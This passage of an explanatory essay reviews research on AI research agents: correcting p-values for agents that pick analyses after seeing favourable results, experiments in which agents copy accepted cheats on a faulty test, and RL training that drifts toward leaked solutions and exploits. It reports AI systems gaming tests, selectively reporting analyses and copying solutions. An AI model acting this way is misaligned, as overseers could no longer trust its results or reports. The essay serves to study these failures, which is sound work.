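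A bigger advantage is that researchers can erase an agent's memory and make it repeat its work. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct an agent's p-value.

1. The agent analyses the data and delivers a p-value with the code that produced it.
2. The researchers draw many subsamples of the data and run the code on each one, which tells them where the analysis looks as favourable as it did originally.
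3. They reset the agent, let it start afresh on subsamples, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
4. They divide the frequency of that choice on favourable subsamples by its frequency overall. The ratio is called λ.

By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the original. If an agent chooses an analysis on 30% of all subsamples but on 60% of the favourable ones, λ is 2, and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, this correction reduced the rate of false findings to nearly 5%. The correction needs no theory of how the agent searches, but it assumes that the agent's selection habits stabilise as the dataset grows and that the agent describes its analysis accurately.

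The method also showed that agents behave inconsistently. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to one analysis throughout. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't fix the problem because they had chosen the tests after looking at the data.

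In principle, developers could replay a research agent on different validation samples to see whether it still chooses the same method. Each replay would take about as much computation as the original run, which is practical for a statistical analysis but much less so for days of training on GPUs.

### Copies of one model, and cheating that spreads

When a human laboratory reruns another's experiment, it brings different habits and a different idea of what needs checking, but copies of one model may not. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of reaching a false conclusion. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten instead rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is 10%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that people who combine many such studies could become far too confident.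 Researchers in a human field share assumptions too, but copies of one model have far more in common.

Agents in a team can also copy bad practice from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete, so an agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

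When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, a shared file showed each agent the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those two figures may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat. An agent saw one only if a teammate had already cheated on the same problem, and some problems may be more tempting than others. Vaid addressed this in further experiments by planting one accepted cheat in the file, which raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the main model, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. The starting rate of 44% probably reflects a sentence telling agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. In a separate comparison, that sentence alone raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68.

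Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat was unlabeled and 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

Agents also carried the habit to a second problem. Within one conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again when the file was empty, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. So the habit mostly ended with the conversation, and the agents' weights never changed.

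Two results limit how far these findings apply. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw one. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on another. About 80% of all sessions used GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

The cheating is specification gaming, but it spread in a way that has a parallel in human research. When reviewers keep accepting papers with weak baselines, new authors learn that a weak baseline is good enough. Teams of research agents often share a leaderboard, as they did in Anthropic's August trial, and a high place on it could work like the "accepted" label. Vaid didn't test whether picking seeds spreads the same way. The proposed remedy, to label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, would also suit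 a leaderboard.

### When the score changes the weights

Most of the experiments on agents instruct an already trained model to raise a score. The claim also concerns models that developers train to score highly. METR's tests provide only indirect evidence about these models, because o3 received no reward for its scores in the tests. METR infers that o3 had learned to cheat during its training.

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, provide more direct evidence. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 12 Kaggle tasks, each in a separate training run. The model wrote a program to solve the task, and the program's test score was the reward. On one text classification task, the model drifted towards fast programs, even though slower ones scored higher. Eventually it wrote only a simple logistic regression that ran in under a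 second and scored 0.64.

The cause was a flaw in the training procedure. In a given period, a kind of program influences the weights in proportion to

π · A / Δt

where π is the probability that the model writes it, A is how far its reward exceeds the average, and Δt is its running time. A program that takes one second therefore gets 600 times as many updates as one that takes ten minutes. Yang and colleagues multiplied each update by Δt, which cancels the advantage.

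On another task, the model had to pick out the phrase that expressed a tweet's sentiment. It stopped using the training data and wrote a program that applied the contest's scoring formula to phrases in the test tweets. This was a poor shortcut, but it didn't use the test answers. Yang and colleagues countered it by giving partial credit for steps such as loading the data and training a model. They had a separate, unchanging copy of the model insert the messages that recorded these steps, so that the agent couldn't earn credit by printing the messages without doing the work.

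Their own headline result has the familiar problem of selection on test scores. They report that the trained model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22%, but they used the test score as the reward throughout training, then chose the best of the model's 128 final programs by that same score. The larger gaps are probably real, but a small lead, such as 0.663 to 0.638 over GPT-4o on the text classification task, could owe a good deal to selection.

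Later work had to guard against similar drift. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) trained agents on 22 of the simpler contests in MLE-bench to make progress quickly. To keep the agents from gaining reward by failing fast, the researchers counted every failed program as having used the full time limit and gave it a fixed penalty. In the training experiment by Si and colleagues, the model that converged on two simple tricks also came to reason much more briefly. Ideas that followed long reasoning crashed more often and so received less reward. Si and colleagues briefly tried rewarding longer or more varied ideas, without clear gains.

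Outright exploits are better documented in training on other programming tasks. In *Kevin* (2025), small models learning to write fast code for graphics processors often copied the reference solution instead. When a task is too hard for a model, the copies may be the only attempts that earn any reward, so training reinforces copying. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that in one early run, agents recovered leaked solutions in 12.33% of all attempts at one set of coding tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. By these figures, an attempt that recovered a leaked solution was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. The researchers then removed the leaks they had identified.

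Such leaks are hard to eliminate in advance. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of code during the run, even though they had audited the training tasks beforehand. Some tasks had revealed hidden test names or solutions, and others were broken.

Training on scores therefore changes behaviour, towards solutions that are reliable and take little compute, and towards exploits where they exist. None of these studies measured whether it also teaches an agent to pick lucky seeds or neglect baselines. The procedure that Yang and colleagues used could have taught an agent to pick lucky seeds, since every program for a task was scored on the same test set, and a program that fixed a lucky seed would have earned the same extra reward each time. A direct test would train one copy of an agent on scores that luck can inflate and another on scores averaged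 over many seeds, then give both a new project and compare how they choose and report their runs.

### Research without a benchmark

The errors in the human benchmark record were all wrong numbers, and people found them by measuring again. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is about work that can't be checked this way. It calls a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, like deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are hard to supervise, meaning that people systematically misjudge them.

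Two examples matter most for AI safety. It isn't safe to give a powerful system the chance to cause serious harm just to see whether it would, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests on weaker models, and must judge how much these reveal. They must also combine many studies with overlapping assumptions into one estimate of risk. Neither task has a test set, so a mistaken judgment wouldn't show up as a lower score on fresh data.

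Agents may also make mistakes that we could not predict from records of human mistakes. The paper's example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. Human reviewers may not think to check for that. In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such errors, as reruns did for optimizers and recommender systems. But if a mistaken safety assessment leads a company to release a dangerous system, the correction may come too late.

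One part of the precedent carries over to agents. If developers train or select agents on reviewers' approval, that approval becomes a score, and reviewers will tend to like the most persuasive of many reports more than it deserves. The errors that remain will be those reviewers are least likely to notice. But a second panel with the same blind spots would approve the same report, so repeating the review wouldn't reveal the errors. METR adds that reward hacking may hold back safety research more than capabilities research, because capabilities have more robust measures, such as a model's loss or a program's speed.

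Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, that much useful safety work can already be scored. Public benchmarks exist for deception, jailbreaks and the other faults in their August trial, so a remedy can be judged by its benchmark score instead of by a fallible person. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

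This reply is good but limited, and the benchmark precedent applies directly to the work it covers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the same study, acknowledges that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that nobody checked whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Deciding whether a set of questions adequately represents deception is a fuzzy task. People made that decision in August, and any mistakes in it carried over into the agents' work.
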